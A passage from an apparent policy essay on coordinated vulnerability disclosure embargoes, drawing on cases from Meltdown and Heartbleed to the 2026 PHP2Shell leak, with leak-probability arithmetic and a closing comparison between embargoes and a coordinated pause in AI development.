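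The community debates applications in public, even though the lists are secret. When a security team for Rocky Linux applied in 2023, Neal Gompa objected that community projects' working groups could not obey embargoes because "they cannot keep anything secret". Jeremy Stanley (2023) replied that this was the hardest part of the argument to understand, and asked whether Gompa had a preconceived idea of what such groups were. Applicants can at least see the grounds for an objection and answer it, which the smaller cloud companies that learned of Meltdown from the news could not do.

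Rivals sometimes work together when the same attack hits them. From late August 2023, Google, Cloudflare and Amazon faced record floods of web traffic. The attackers exploited HTTP/2, a protocol that lets a browser send many requests over one connection. They repeatedly opened requests and cancelled them immediately. The server had to work on each request, but cancelled requests did not count towards its limit on open requests. Cloudflare's *HTTP/2 Zero-Day vulnerability results in record-breaking DDoS attacks* (2023) put the peak at 201 million requests a second, from only about 20,000 machines. Google's peak was 398 million, against a previous record of 46 million.

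Almost any server using the protocol could be vulnerable, so the companies needed help from software makers and competitors. *Google mitigated the largest DDoS attack to date* (Kiner and April, 2023) reports that Google shared what it learned with other cloud providers and software maintainers while the attacks were under way. Cloudflare also talked to competitors and alerted web server makers. The companies didn't have to persuade anyone that the flaw was real, because the attacks were already happening. They kept the method, known as Rapid Reset, from other potential attackers until they published together on 10 October.

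Even then, the news spread unevenly. Some hours after the first announcements, Coopersmith (2023) noticed in *CVE-2023-44487* that nobody had posted to the public list that open-source security people rely on, and sent out whatever could be found about 15 projects. Cloudflare conceded that there is no such thing as a "perfect disclosure".

### Small circle or wide readiness

Notification usually starts with whoever can fix the flaw. Manion described three rounds. Vendors who wrote the flawed product or component hear first, and vendors who build it into their own products hear second. In rare cases a third round includes large service providers and operators of critical infrastructure, who can't write the fix but have to install it or keep the network running while others do. Manion suggested waiting until shortly before publication to tell vendors that insist on short embargoes, so that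 their policy doesn't shorten the embargo for everyone.

The companies in the Meltdown and Spectre case used less formal tests for deciding whom to tell. Google's Matt Linton said the company tried to apply "objective criteria" and included chip designers and operating system maintainers, among others. Christopher Robinson of Red Hat would include anyone who could add value, but noted that not everyone needs the full details. Sharing only some details helps with the hardest cases, because a cloud company can schedule engineers for a certain week without knowing what they will install.

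Each additional person told makes a leak more likely. If each insider independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of letting the secret out, it holds about 98% of the time with 16 insiders, the number at the Redmond meeting, and about 14% of the time with 2,000. Thousands of people worked on Meltdown and Spectre, and Microsoft's Eric Doerr found it shocking that the secret lasted as long as it did, so the real risk per person was probably much lower. But the total risk keeps growing with each new insider, while the added benefit usually shrinks. The first few write the fixes, the next few dozen test them, and after that most people are only gaining time to prepare.

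The DNS group told few people in advance and accepted that operators would learn of the patch on the day it came out, which is partly why so many distrusted it. CERT/CC leans toward telling more people. Telling a small group makes sense when a few vendors can protect most users by themselves, as with automatic updates, and telling a large one makes sense when thousands of operators each have to act.

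### When a government can demand the secret

A convener that trusts every company it tells may still be unable to control what their governments learn. When Intel briefed Chinese customers about Meltdown, critics worried that the Chinese government might be eavesdropping. It has had less need to do so since 1 September 2021, when a Chinese rule began requiring makers of network products in China to report flaws in them to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. The rule also forbids researchers to share unpublished flaws with anyone abroad except the product's maker.

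Within three months, a prominent case tested where a finder's loyalties should lie. Chen Zhaojun, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud, found a critical flaw in Log4j, a free component that many programs use to keep logs. The flaw let an attacker take complete control of a system. Chen told the Apache Software Foundation, whose volunteers maintain Log4j, on 24 November 2021, according to ZDNet's *Chinese regulators suspend Alibaba Cloud over failure to report Log4j vulnerability*. Apache released a patch on 6 December, though SecurityWeek reported that attackers had probably begun exploiting the flaw before then.

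Chen had followed the norms of coordinated disclosure, and foreign experts said so publicly. The ministry objected that it had heard about the flaw from a third party rather than from Alibaba, according to Asia Financial. The South China Morning Post reported that the ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud from its threat-intelligence partnership programme for six months and made any return dependent on the company's internal reforms. The two-day duty falls on a product's maker, and Log4j was Apache's product, so it isn't clear that Alibaba broke the rule. The ministry could still punish Alibaba by suspending a partnership the company valued.

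This leaves a convener with unattractive choices. Leaving Chinese vendors out exposes their customers when other vendors release their patches. If the convener includes them early, it has to assume that the ministry will know within two days and may use the flaw before others have fixed it. Telling them a day or two before publication, as Manion suggested for vendors with short embargoes, limits the damage but gives them hardly any time to prepare. AI labs in several countries would face the same problem whenever they shared something that a government wanted to know.

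### What successful conveners share

A convener does not always need to be neutral. CERT/CC depends on its neutrality, but Google and Cloudflare competed with the companies they called, and Kaminsky had a conference talk to promote. The traits below recur more often than neutrality, and each is paired with a question to ask about an AI body such as the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

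1. Staying away has a cost. A DNS vendor that ignored Kaminsky would have had no patch when he gave his talk, and a distributor outside the Linux lists gets no early warning. What would a lab lose by refusing to take part?
2. The parties can check the problem for themselves. Kaminsky could show that the attack worked, and the victims of Rapid Reset could see it in their own traffic. Could rival labs examine the evidence behind a call to act, or would they have to take one lab's word for it?
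3. The convener already knows whom to call. Vixie knew the DNS engineers personally, and CERT/CC has vendors' accounts on file. Does the body have a contact at every lab who can commit the company to something within days?
4. Outsiders can understand who gets in and why. The Linux lists publish their conditions, while Intel had to explain its choices to Congress afterwards. Could a smaller lab, or one in another country, tell in advance whether it would be included?
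5. No single party can put off the end. Kaminsky's talk, CERT/CC's 45 days and the Linux lists' 14 days all worked this way. Who would decide that a joint response by AI labs was over, and could one lab drag it out?

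## How embargoes leak and what happens then

A convener can set a date but can't guarantee that the secret will last until then. The Meltdown embargo ended six days early, and in 2008 the details of the DNS flaw came out 17 days before Kaminsky had hoped. Embargoes that end early usually do so for one or more of six reasons.

1. A visible code change. Fixing software means changing it, and open-source developers usually work in public. The hurried Linux patches for Meltdown gave careful readers their first clue.
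2. An insider's slip. Someone who knows the secret publishes part of it by mistake. A bug report on Launchpad, a site where developers track faults, describes such a case. The developers of the programming language PHP had asked for two more weeks to test a patch, but they had mistakenly marked their own entry on the flaw as public.
3. Press inference. Reporters or hobbyists put together clues that each look harmless, as The Register did with Meltdown.
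4. A party publishing first. An insider decides not to wait for the others, as the software distributor Chainguard did with PHP in October 2026.
5. Independent rediscovery. Someone outside the embargo finds the same flaw. This happened with Heartbleed in 2014.
6. Attacks already under way. In early 2021 Microsoft was preparing fixes for its Exchange email server when hackers began using the flaws widely. It published on 2 March, a week earlier than planned.

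Better discipline among insiders can, at least in principle, prevent the first four but not the last two, which can happen without anyone breaking a promise.

### Heartbleed: two finders in two weeks

OpenSSL is free software that many websites use to encrypt their traffic. Its heartbeat feature lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first computer sends a message and states its length, and the second sends the message back. OpenSSL didn't check the stated length, so an attacker could send one byte, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and receive whatever lay next to that byte in the server's memory, which might include passwords or the site's secret key. *The Matter of Heartbleed*, a 2014 study by Zakir Durumeric and colleagues, estimated that between 24% and 55% of popular encrypted sites were vulnerable at first.

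Ben Grubb of the Sydney Morning Herald later reconstructed the timeline. Neel Mehta of Google's security team had found the flaw by 21 March 2014, and Google began patching its own servers. Cloudflare knew by the end of the month. Google didn't tell the OpenSSL developers, who could fix the flaw for everyone, until 1 April. Google said it had already warned some infrastructure companies but didn't name them. OpenSSL planned to publish on 9 April.

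A day or so after Google's report, engineers at the Finnish firm Codenomicon found the same flaw while testing their own security tools, and told Finland's national cybersecurity centre. Word was also spreading through personal contacts. Akamai, which delivers web pages for other companies, patched its servers on 4 April after a tip from someone in the OpenSSL community. Red Hat heard on 6 April and offered the details to other Linux distributors. Debian got them in time, but Ubuntu asked and was still waiting when the flaw became public. Facebook had advance notice, but Amazon, Yahoo and Twitter did not.

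On 7 April the Finnish centre passed Codenomicon's discovery on to OpenSSL. The developers reasoned that two discoveries so close together made it riskier to leave the flaw unpatched, so they published the same day, two days ahead of plan. Researchers soon extracted passwords from Yahoo's mail service, and a thief used the flaw to steal the social insurance numbers of about 900 taxpayers from the Canada Revenue Agency.

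Durumeric and colleagues found no evidence of large-scale attacks before the announcement, so the embargo seems to have kept the vulnerability secret from attackers. The two lost days mattered most to distributors such as Ubuntu, which might have had packages ready by 9 April. Yahoo would probably have been unprepared on either date, because nobody was responsible for deciding which large sites to tell.

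### PHP2Shell: the leak of October 2026

PHP runs about 70% of websites. The two flaws known as PHP2Shell both involve how PHP handles memory and errors. In *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), the PHP Foundation, the nonprofit that funds much of the language's development, explained that if a request hit its memory limit at the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-built data behind and later treat it as valid. An attacker could use this to run code on some servers without logging in. The second flaw let one request use memory that belonged to an earlier one.

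A PHP developer had noticed the first signs of the memory problem in 2024, but nobody then knew how to exploit it. Every proposed fix had drawbacks, such as breaking older programs. The security team worked by consensus and couldn't agree on a fix, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation called the delay "a structural failure".

On 30 July 2026 the security firm Calif began auditing PHP under OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme. Calif reported a working attack on 11 August. According to the Foundation, OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day, and the security firm Wiz reported further ways to exploit it on 24 August. OpenAI's Clint Gibler gave a slightly different order, saying that OpenAI and Wiz found the bug in the weeks after Calif did.

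The fix then had to reach the vendors who distribute PHP. Its developers publish source code, and most people install versions that Debian, Ubuntu, Red Hat and others build from it. Volker Dusch, who handled much of the communication, described the work in an interview with Barnes (2026), *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*. The PHP team helped prepare fixes for versions it no longer supported, and OpenAI and Wiz contacted large cloud hosts the team didn't know. Cloudflare and similar companies prepared filters to protect sites that would be slow to update. Close to 100 vendors took part and agreed to publish on 22 October.

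The embargo held until 20 October, when the flaws' catalogue numbers began circulating online. A Hacker News user called petecooper was among those who posted them, to warn others that an urgent release was coming. According to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*, the user later apologised and said a contact had told them there was no embargo. People can learn almost nothing about a flaw from its number, but these numbers were enough to show them where to look. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026) reported Gibler telling readers that people everywhere immediately began hunting for the bug and trying to write attack code. Calif then mistakenly published a video of its attack working, and copies spread before it deleted the video.

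The PHP team brought the release forward by one day but could not publish immediately because distributors were still packaging the fix, as Greig (2026) reported in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*. At 07:41 UTC on 21 October, more than six hours before the new release time, Chainguard published software images that contained the fix. Anyone could then study the fix before most PHP users could install it.

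*Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) sets out both sides of the dispute. A researcher told Chainguard on 16 October that something was coming in PHP, and that night the company found the flaw itself, using an AI model and a basic prompt. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, defended the decision by arguing that the bug was easy to find, that much about the fix was already public, and that other vendors had confirmed attacks, at which point disclosure guidelines allow early release. Nils Adermann, a Foundation board member, replied that people had only been probing and that nobody had confirmed a working exploit. Barnes sided with Adermann, arguing that someone is always probing, so no embargo could survive if probing were enough to end it.

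Lorenc's first reason is stronger than his third. If one company could find the flaw in a night, others could too, though Chainguard knew which program to search. The evidence of attacks is mixed. Amazon recorded an attempt on 17 October, four days before the patches, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), but the Foundation found no functional exploit in circulation by the release. Even if Lorenc was right about the danger, publishing alone protected Chainguard's users while putting everyone else's at some added risk. Broadcom (2026), which sells competing images, emphasized that it had held back its own images until the official release and shipped them within an hour of it.

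Many site owners acted before it was clear who was right. Britain took more than 30 government services offline, and Dutch, German, Belgian and French sites also closed as a precaution. TechRadar's *PHP security crisis* listed Wikipedia and the Internet Archive among the sites affected. McElroy (2026) reported in *UK orders dozens of official websites offline after flaw warnings* that the BBC also acted to protect its services.

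Mass activity began shortly after the patches came out (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*). A week later, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that attackers had compromised 24 firewalls. On 19 November, PHP patched another seven critical problems, one of which was an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell (Arghire, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

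In *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, Whittaker (2026) judged that the embargo had largely held, since the mass hacking that many expected did not follow. Whittaker also thought everyone had been lucky that the flaws were hard to exploit. By December people were asking whether the industry had overreacted, as Irei (2026) did in *PHP2Shell postmortem*. The shutdowns look excessive now partly because so few attacks succeeded, which nobody could have known on 21 October. There is a fairly good case that the embargo succeeded, because it kept the details from the public for 70 days and the largest hosts had their fixes before the rest of the world knew what to look for.

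### Ranking the possible orders of events

Allen Householder and Jonathan Spring of CERT/CC published a more careful way to compare such cases in 2021. Their state-based model follows six events:

- the vendor learns of the flaw
- a fix is ready
- users install the fix
- the public learns of the flaw
- attack code becomes public
- attacks occur

Some orders are impossible, since nobody can install a fix before it exists. Under the model's assumptions, a vendor also hears of a flaw as soon as the public does, and public attack code makes the flaw itself public. These constraints leave 70 possible orders.

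Householder and Spring then list 12 preferences. Nine are for each of the vendor's three steps to come before each of the other three events. The other three are for the public to learn of the flaw before attack code appears, for the public to learn of it before attacks begin, and for attack code to appear before attacks begin. The best order meets all 12, and the worst, in which attacks come first and the fix last, meets none. The ranking is only partial, because two orders can each meet a preference that the other misses.

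Heartbleed meets nine of the 12 if OpenSSL counts as the vendor and installation of the fix by most users came last. PHP2Shell also meets nine by Adermann's account, but only seven if Amazon's 17 October record counts as an attack, because the attack then came before both public knowledge and public attack code. Rapid Reset, which Google and its competitors discovered when they were attacked, meets about five.

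Luck also plays a part. If each next event were drawn at random from those still possible, a fix would be ready before the public knew of the flaw in one case in nine, and users would have installed it by then in one case in 27. An industry that does much better than that is showing some skill. When several vendors are involved, each has its own three steps, but they all share the other three events, so a leak from one vendor changes the order of events for all of them.

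### The arithmetic of a secret

Suppose each organisation in an embargo has the same chance, p, of leaking in any month, and that leaks are independent. One organisation keeps the secret for one month with probability 1 − p. For n organisations to keep it for t months, that has to happen n times t times in a row, so the secret survives with probability (1 − p)^(nt). With p at 1%, which is an illustrative figure and not a measurement, the results are:

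| Organisations | Months | Chance the secret survives |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 90% |
| 5 | 6 | 74% |
| 30 | 2 | 55% |
| 30 | 6 | 16% |
| 100 | 1 | 37% |

The risk of a leak depends on the number of vendors multiplied by the length of the embargo, so doubling the length raises the risk as much as doubling the number of vendors. Telling vendors in stages therefore lowers the risk. If 100 vendors all know for ten weeks, the secret survives 8% of the time. If five know for ten weeks and the other 95 know only for the last week, it survives about 69% of the time.

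Real leaks are less regular than the formula assumes, and the risk probably rises towards the end, when more people handle the fix and there are more signs of it to notice. The formula also leaves out discovery by outsiders. If an outsider has a chance r of finding the flaw in any month, the result must be multiplied by (1 − r)^t. Keeping the group small doesn't reduce this risk, because it doesn't depend on the number of organisations.

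### Rediscovery before and after AI

Two studies from 2017 tried to measure how often outsiders find the same flaw. *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, examined more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in browsers, Android and OpenSSL, and estimated that two or more parties independently found 15% to 20% of them within a year. For Android alone, the figure reached 20% within 90 days. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, studied about 200 privately held exploits. It estimated that outsiders publicly disclosed about 5.7% of the underlying flaws in a year, and that an exploit lasted 6.9 years on average.

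The estimates differ partly because *Taking Stock*, by Herr and colleagues, examined flaws reported to vendors, often in heavily searched software, while RAND examined flaws from a private stockpile. Both made a 90-day embargo look fairly safe from rediscovery. An outsider would find the flaw within 90 days in about 1.5% of cases at RAND's rate, and in about 5% at the higher general rate from *Taking Stock*.

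PHP2Shell doesn't fit those numbers. At 20% a year, the chance of a second discovery within 13 days is under 1%. According to the Foundation, two teams reported the same root cause on the first day and a third followed by day 13. Trail of Bits, another security firm, also found the flaws during an audit, and Chainguard found one of them in a night. These teams were not entirely independent, since Calif worked under OpenAI's programme and Chainguard had a tip, and one famous flaw isn't enough to estimate a general rate. But several of the searchers were using similar AI tools on the same program in the same few months, and people who search in similar ways are likely to find similar flaws. The 2017 rates now seem to reflect how fast people found flaws by hand.

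If that rate rose, embargoes would stay useful for much less time. With a hypothetical 30% chance each month that outsiders using AI tools would find a flaw, it would have about an 84% chance of staying undiscovered for two weeks, but only about a one-in-three chance of staying undiscovered for three months. Dusch also pointed out that anyone can now turn a patch, or even a finished program, into an attack much faster than before. This makes it more dangerous for one vendor to publish hours ahead of the rest, so rivals have reason to coordinate their release times more tightly even as they keep secrets for less time.

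Vendors can't easily shorten the work to match. PHP's developers had their best people on the fix full time and still needed ten weeks to prepare it and pass it to distributors. AI has also increased the number of reports. From July to mid-October, the PHP security team published 15 flaws but also handled over 100 reports that were wrong, repeated an earlier one or described a problem the team couldn't reproduce. The team uses AI to sort reports, but a member must read each one and try to reproduce the problem before giving a verdict (Daubois, 2026, *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*). For now, AI shortens the time a flaw stays secret more than the time needed to write and distribute a fix, so vendors will probably have to publish before all the work is finished more often.

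### Publishing at once

When a secret gets out, those keeping it usually publish as soon as possible. Google did so with Meltdown on 3 January 2018, and OpenSSL did so with Heartbleed within hours of learning that someone else had also found the bug. Vultron, CERT/CC's later protocol for multi-party cases, ends an embargo once the flaw or attack code is public, and recommends ending it early if there is evidence of attacks. By then, silence mostly helps attackers, who already have the clues, while users don't know they need to act.

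Publication is a good fallback because the parties already planned to publish. A vendor with a patch ready on day 50 can release it that day, and users who install it are protected from the flaw whether or not the other vendors kept their word. The vendors don't need to find the leaker or negotiate a new agreement first, and one that would have liked another week has little reason to delay once the flaw is public.

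The fallback works less well the earlier the leak comes. If no patch exists, vendors can only tell people how to reduce the risk. PHP's advisory listed settings to change, and Cloudflare and others had filters ready, but site owners who could use neither had to take their sites offline or accept the risk. A patch also protects only those who install it. Cisco's security researchers estimated that roughly half of the vulnerable PHP systems might never be patched, so the announcement did little for their owners except alert attackers to the flaw.

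## What keeps rival vendors to an embargo

Courts play almost no part in embargoes. Some participants sign non-disclosure agreements, as the Meltdown companies did, but many sign nothing, and a company that wanted to sue would have to prove who had leaked. Mathy Vanhoef, a researcher at KU Leuven who has run two embargoes on Wi-Fi flaws, spent the last two months of the second one searching Google and Twitter for keywords that might reveal a leak. He writes on FragAttacks (2021), the website for those flaws, that such searches can catch an innocent leak, but that a malicious one is much harder, if not impossible, to detect. Competitors mostly keep quiet anyway, because of several pressures that have little to do with the law.

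### A date that vendors can't bargain over

When Google's Project Zero started in 2014, vendors took more than six months to fix some flaws. In 2019 they fixed 97.7% of the team's reports within its 90-day limit, according to Willis (2020). The deadline may not be the only reason for the improvement, but it means vendors gain nothing by stalling, because Project Zero publishes whether or not a patch exists. It applies the same rule to Google's own products. Willis counted only two exceptions in the team's first five years.

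A fixed date also makes it easier for rivals to wait for one another. The fastest vendor knows the longest it will have to hold its patch back, and the slowest can't keep asking for another month.

Project Zero has changed its policy several times on what happens when a vendor fixes a flaw before the deadline. The table gives the day it would publish the details of a flaw fixed on day 20 and of one fixed on day 85.

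| Project Zero's rule | Fixed on day 20 | Fixed on day 85 |
|---|---|---|
| To 2019: at the fix or at 90 days, whichever is earlier | About day 20 | About day 85 |
| 2020: always at 90 days | Day 90 | Day 90 |
| 2021 to November 2026: 30 days after a fix that meets the 90-day limit | Day 50 | Day 115 |
| From 13 November 2026: always at 90 days | Day 90 | Day 90 |
| From 2 February 2027: always at 60 days | Day 60 | Day 60 |
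| From 3 January 2028: always at 30 days | Day 30 | Day 30 |

Under the oldest rule, a vendor that fixed a flaw quickly only caused it to be published sooner. The 2020 rule rewarded speed by giving customers more time to install the patch. Under the 2027 and 2028 rules, the slower vendor's flaw would become public 25 and 55 days, respectively, before its fix exists.

Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, attributes the change to AI. Attackers can now find the same flaws sooner and turn a patch into an attack almost at once, so the 30 days of silence after a fix gave users "a false sense of secrecy". Project Zero also finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, and has no time to negotiate over each one. The vendors it consulted objected that a sudden cut would expose unfixed flaws to attackers. They also warned that companies would fix Project Zero's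 reports ahead of more serious ones, and that some might give up on a deadline they could not meet. The team phased in the cuts because of these objections.

Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the company's own disclosure window from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting with reports made in January 2027. Anthropic also acknowledged that some serious flaws it had reported more than 90 days earlier were still unpublished, and gave their maintainers another 30 days. A deadline puts much less pressure on maintainers if the finder lets it slip, and a finder who uses AI to produce reports in bulk has many more deadlines to keep.

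CERT/CC's 45-day deadline puts similar pressure on vendors. The Linux distributors' limit is only 14 days, but it starts later. Openwall encourages finders to go to the software's own developers first, so that a fix is ready when the distributors hear of the flaw and they only have to package and test it. Openwall prefers embargoes shorter than seven days.

### KRACK and the cost of patching early

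In 2017, Vanhoef was rereading OpenBSD code when he noticed a line that installed an encryption key and wondered what would happen if it ran twice.

When a device joins a Wi-Fi network protected by the WPA2 standard, it exchanges four messages with the router. After the third message, the device installs a new key and starts numbering its packets from zero. It encrypts each packet with a stream of data made from the key and the packet's number, which is safe only if no number repeats under the same key. If the router doesn't receive the fourth message, it sends the third again. Many devices then reinstalled the same key and restarted the numbering from zero. An attacker within range could cause this by blocking the fourth message. Two packets would then share one stream, so an attacker who could guess the contents of one could decrypt the other.

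On the KRACK website, Vanhoef says he wrote to the vendors of the tested products around 14 July 2017, with a tentative publication date at the end of August. He wrote to OpenBSD on 15 July and included a suggested patch. Theo de Raadt, who leads OpenBSD, replied that it "is very discouraging" for someone who writes a fix to have to hold it back for a month. As a compromise, Vanhoef let OpenBSD patch the flaw without explaining what the change was for.

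The other vendors' answers showed that the weakness was in the Wi-Fi standard itself, not just in a few products. Vanhoef turned to CERT/CC, which sent a broad warning to vendors on 28 August, and the publication date moved to 16 October. OpenBSD released its patch on 30 August, 47 days before publication. Vanhoef later regretted the compromise, because anyone who studied the patch might have rediscovered the flaw. He decided to notify OpenBSD closer to the end of future embargoes.

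OpenBSD developer Stefan Sperling gave a different account in a comment reproduced on isopenbsdsecu.re's *Embargoes handling*, a page critical of the project. OpenBSD had complained from the start that six weeks was too long. Its developers had already begun preparing the release when the date moved, so they kept to the original agreement, and Sperling says Vanhoef consented. Sperling's larger objection was that a longer embargo would leave OpenBSD's users exposed to insiders, and "we have no idea who the other insiders are". On the day of publication, Fichtner (2017), in *OpenBSD Repremianded for Patching Krack Attacks Vunerability*, pointed out that 30 August was the end of August, so OpenBSD had kept to the first deadline.

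By both accounts, OpenBSD had permission, so Vanhoef's plan to notify it later in future wasn't punishment for a broken promise. He was protecting the vendors who first heard of the flaw on 28 August and would have had two days to respond under the original date. OpenBSD wanted to protect its own users, for whom a fix had been available since July. Both positions seem reasonable, but Vanhoef had shared the information and could decide who would get it next time.

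Another case that year looks worse for OpenBSD. The security firm Qualys found Stack Clash, a set of flaws in how operating systems keep a program's working memory apart from the rest of its memory. Qualys (2017) wrote that OpenBSD agreed to an embargo until 30 May before receiving any details, then publicly patched two parts of its system around 18 May and never explained why. According to the website isopenbsdsecu.re, OpenBSD has never technically broken an embargo, but that is hard to reconcile with Qualys's account. Qualys publicly asked what it should do the next time it found a flaw that affected OpenBSD and other systems.

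Colin Percival, a former FreeBSD security officer, thought de Raadt had no interest in being "a productive member of the community", though he did not accuse de Raadt of breaking embargoes he had agreed to. In 2018 de Raadt complained that Intel had given OpenBSD no advance notice of L1TF, another processor flaw. The website isopenbsdsecu.re suggests that this history also explains why OpenBSD was left out of a later embargo on a flaw in Xorg, which draws windows on many Unix-like systems.

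A vendor excluded from an embargo may have no patch ready when a flaw becomes public. When OpenSSL published another group of flaws in June 2014, most other systems had patches available, while OpenBSD's Theo de Raadt was apologising to users and promising fixes within hours. But a month earlier he had declined to join a private mailing list because OpenBSD's developers were unpaid and had no time for it. So late notice is a weak threat to projects like OpenBSD, which don't much want to be told early.

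Vanhoef was more flexible with Microsoft. The FragAttacks flaws were due for publication on 9 March 2021. About a week before, Vanhoef and two industry bodies agreed to a two-month delay, but Microsoft had already committed to shipping some of its patches. Vanhoef let it release them without explanation, 63 days before publication. That gap was longer than OpenBSD's, but the other vendors had already had months to prepare, while in the KRACK case many had only just heard. Microsoft probably also benefited from not publishing its source code, which made its patches harder to read.

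### Rules in writing

Most embargo groups also write down what members may do with a secret. Openwall's lists use the Traffic Light Protocol, a system of colour labels for how widely recipients may share information. Embargoed messages are labelled amber, which restricts them to the colleagues preparing the fix. When the embargo ends, the label changes to white and anyone may share the information. The messages may also become public, so members know outsiders may later read how they behaved.

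After Meltdown, Linux developers added a separate process for hardware flaws, *Embargoed hardware issues*, to the kernel documentation. Their hardware security team isn't a formal body and can't sign non-disclosure agreements, so it offers a memorandum of understanding instead, in which developers pledge to keep the information confidential. The team removes anyone who breaks the pledge from the current case and all related mailing lists, and excludes them from future cases. The document calls this "a highly effective deterrent in our community". That is plausible for kernel developers, whose standing depends on their peers letting them work on hard problems.

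Several of the rules seem to address what went wrong in 2017. The company that reports a flaw should list everyone it has told or plans to tell, so that developers know which competitors they can talk to. If the team wants to bring in another expert, the company has five working days to object, and silence counts as agreement. Developers may not test fixes on their employers' shared machines. The parties may not extend an embargo to fit a conference talk, and nobody gets the finished fix ahead of anyone else. AMD's contact for the process is Tom Lendacky, whose email about "speculative references" helped reveal Meltdown early.

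### A fix that anyone can examine

When an embargo ends, outsiders can check whether the vendor fixed the flaw. Customers can see whether their vendor has released a patch, and researchers can compare the old and new versions of the software to see whether the patch works. Vendors have sometimes fixed only the symptom, which Willis called "papering over the cracks", so attackers could revive the attack with a small change. Since 2020, Project Zero has added details of an incomplete fix to the existing report without setting a new deadline, so a vendor gains no time by shipping a poor patch.

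In July 2025 Project Zero also began publishing the vendor, product and deadline within about a week of each report (Willis, 2025). In November 2026, for example, its *reporting transparency* page listed a deadline of 28 January 2027 for Apple to deal with several flaws reported on 30 October. Anyone can track the deadline and ask Apple about it afterwards.

This kind of checking works less well when the vendor never ships the code. Silvanovich explains that Project Zero often exchanged several messages with a vendor to agree on whether a flaw was fixed, particularly in code that users don't receive. Under the new policy, Project Zero still tracks fixes, but its decision to publish no longer depends on them.

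### Delay, privilege and profit

Secrecy benefits vendors that don't want to hurry to fix a flaw. Before there were deadlines, a vendor could keep a flaw secret indefinitely while its customers remained vulnerable. Deadlines limit this delay, but each extension allows more of it, and those who ask for extensions are usually the ones who did the least with the time they had.

Early notice is also worth money, as Meltdown showed when some cloud companies got a head start on others. In a post about Heartbleed on his blog, flak, the developer Ted Unangst asks whether companies got advance warning because they needed to know or because of "who you needed to know". The Linux hardware process deals with this by giving everyone the fix at the same time, although the companies that help write it still know about it earlier.

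An insider could also trade on the secret. In late November 2017, while Intel was still keeping Meltdown quiet, its chief executive, Brian Krzanich, sold Intel shares worth tens of millions of dollars and kept only the number the company required him to hold. Intel said the sale was unrelated to the flaws and followed a prearranged plan. Openwall's members may use a warning only to fix the flaw, which rules out trading on it, but the lists provide no way to investigate anyone's share dealings. Securities regulators do that, and their rules apply with or without an embargo.

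### The case for publishing at once

Some developers reject embargoes altogether. The makers of grsecurity, a hardened version of the Linux kernel, refuse to take part even when someone reports a flaw to them. They argue that embargoes hide which vendors respond quickly and which don't, and that good security shouldn't depend on attackers lacking early information. The first argument has some merit, since a joint release date makes Alder look no faster than Cedar. But immediate publication would reveal that difference by leaving Cedar's customers open to attack, because they can't replace their routers overnight.

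Sperling's objection about unknown insiders is stronger, especially when a vendor already has its own fix and is only waiting for others. But releasing the fix early reveals the flaw to every attacker, while during an embargo only dishonest or careless insiders can misuse or leak it. Which danger is greater depends on how many vendors still have no patch, so an embargo that is right in July can be too long by October.

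A narrower dispute concerns fixes that are already public. Linux kernel developers often place a fix in their open code before anyone announces the flaw. A critic on the oss-sec mailing list argued that attackers who read the code then already know the flaw, and that delaying the announcement only helps the marketing team. Another message on the list said that distributors would probably have to delay their own updates too, leaving most Linux users open to attackers who had worked out the flaw from public messages. Openwall now treats a flaw as public once its fix is, with exceptions for some kernel flaws and for less serious ones in curl, a widely used data-transfer tool.

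AI strengthens the critics' case. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quoted a developer whose AI agents had found a flaw "just by knowing roughly what it was about", before the public patch. Chainguard's one-night discovery after a tip about PHP is similar. Project Zero's public list may now give away more than the team intended, since Willis assumed in 2025 that naming a product would not materially help anyone find the flaw. Silvanovich accepts that the benefit of delay is shrinking but thinks some remains for now, and the team chose to cut gradually to 30 days rather than publish immediately.

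Unangst writes that keeping a secret is unpleasant and that people who want to be rid of one tend to see signs that it is already out. That may explain part of the quarrel over whether the PHP flaw was public when Chainguard released its fix.

### What a short, cheap secret makes possible

A vendor under embargo, like the chipmakers in 2017, gives up very little, because it can keep selling the flawed product and would have had to write the fix anyway. The threat of exclusion can therefore work, since hearing late about the next flaw could easily hurt a vendor more than waiting on this one. OpenBSD considered waiting harmful, and the threat had little effect on it. An AI lab that had to stop training for six months would give up far more than a vendor does, and missing the next warning would be a small loss by comparison.

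The finder's deadline also depends on the secret being kept only briefly. Vendors accept the deadline because they expect the flaw to stay hidden until then, and Project Zero and Anthropic are cutting their limits because they no longer expect flaws to stay hidden for 90 days. The finder can also enforce the deadline alone, by publishing. Labels and pledges of silence are easy to keep for a similar reason, since keeping them mostly means saying nothing.

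Companies sign contracts that last for years and involve enormous sums, and a court can award damages for a large breach as readily as for a small one. Inspection can also work for long promises, since researchers can test a patch whether it took a week or a year to write, and a public list of deadlines works for any length of promise. But outsiders can only inspect what they can get hold of. Project Zero already struggles to confirm fixes that stay on a vendor's own servers, and most of the work that a pause would stop happens on an AI lab's own servers.

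## Why stopping work is harder to agree on than keeping a secret

A pause and an embargo differ in more than what they cost the companies that agree to them.

| | Embargo | Coordinated pause |
|---|---|---|
| What each party withholds | Facts about one flaw, and the patch for it | Development work, such as training runs or AI research |
| For how long | Days to months, up to a set date | Months or years, perhaps until models pass a safety test |
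| Who bears the cost | Mostly customers, who wait for the fix | Mostly the labs, which lose sales and perhaps their position |
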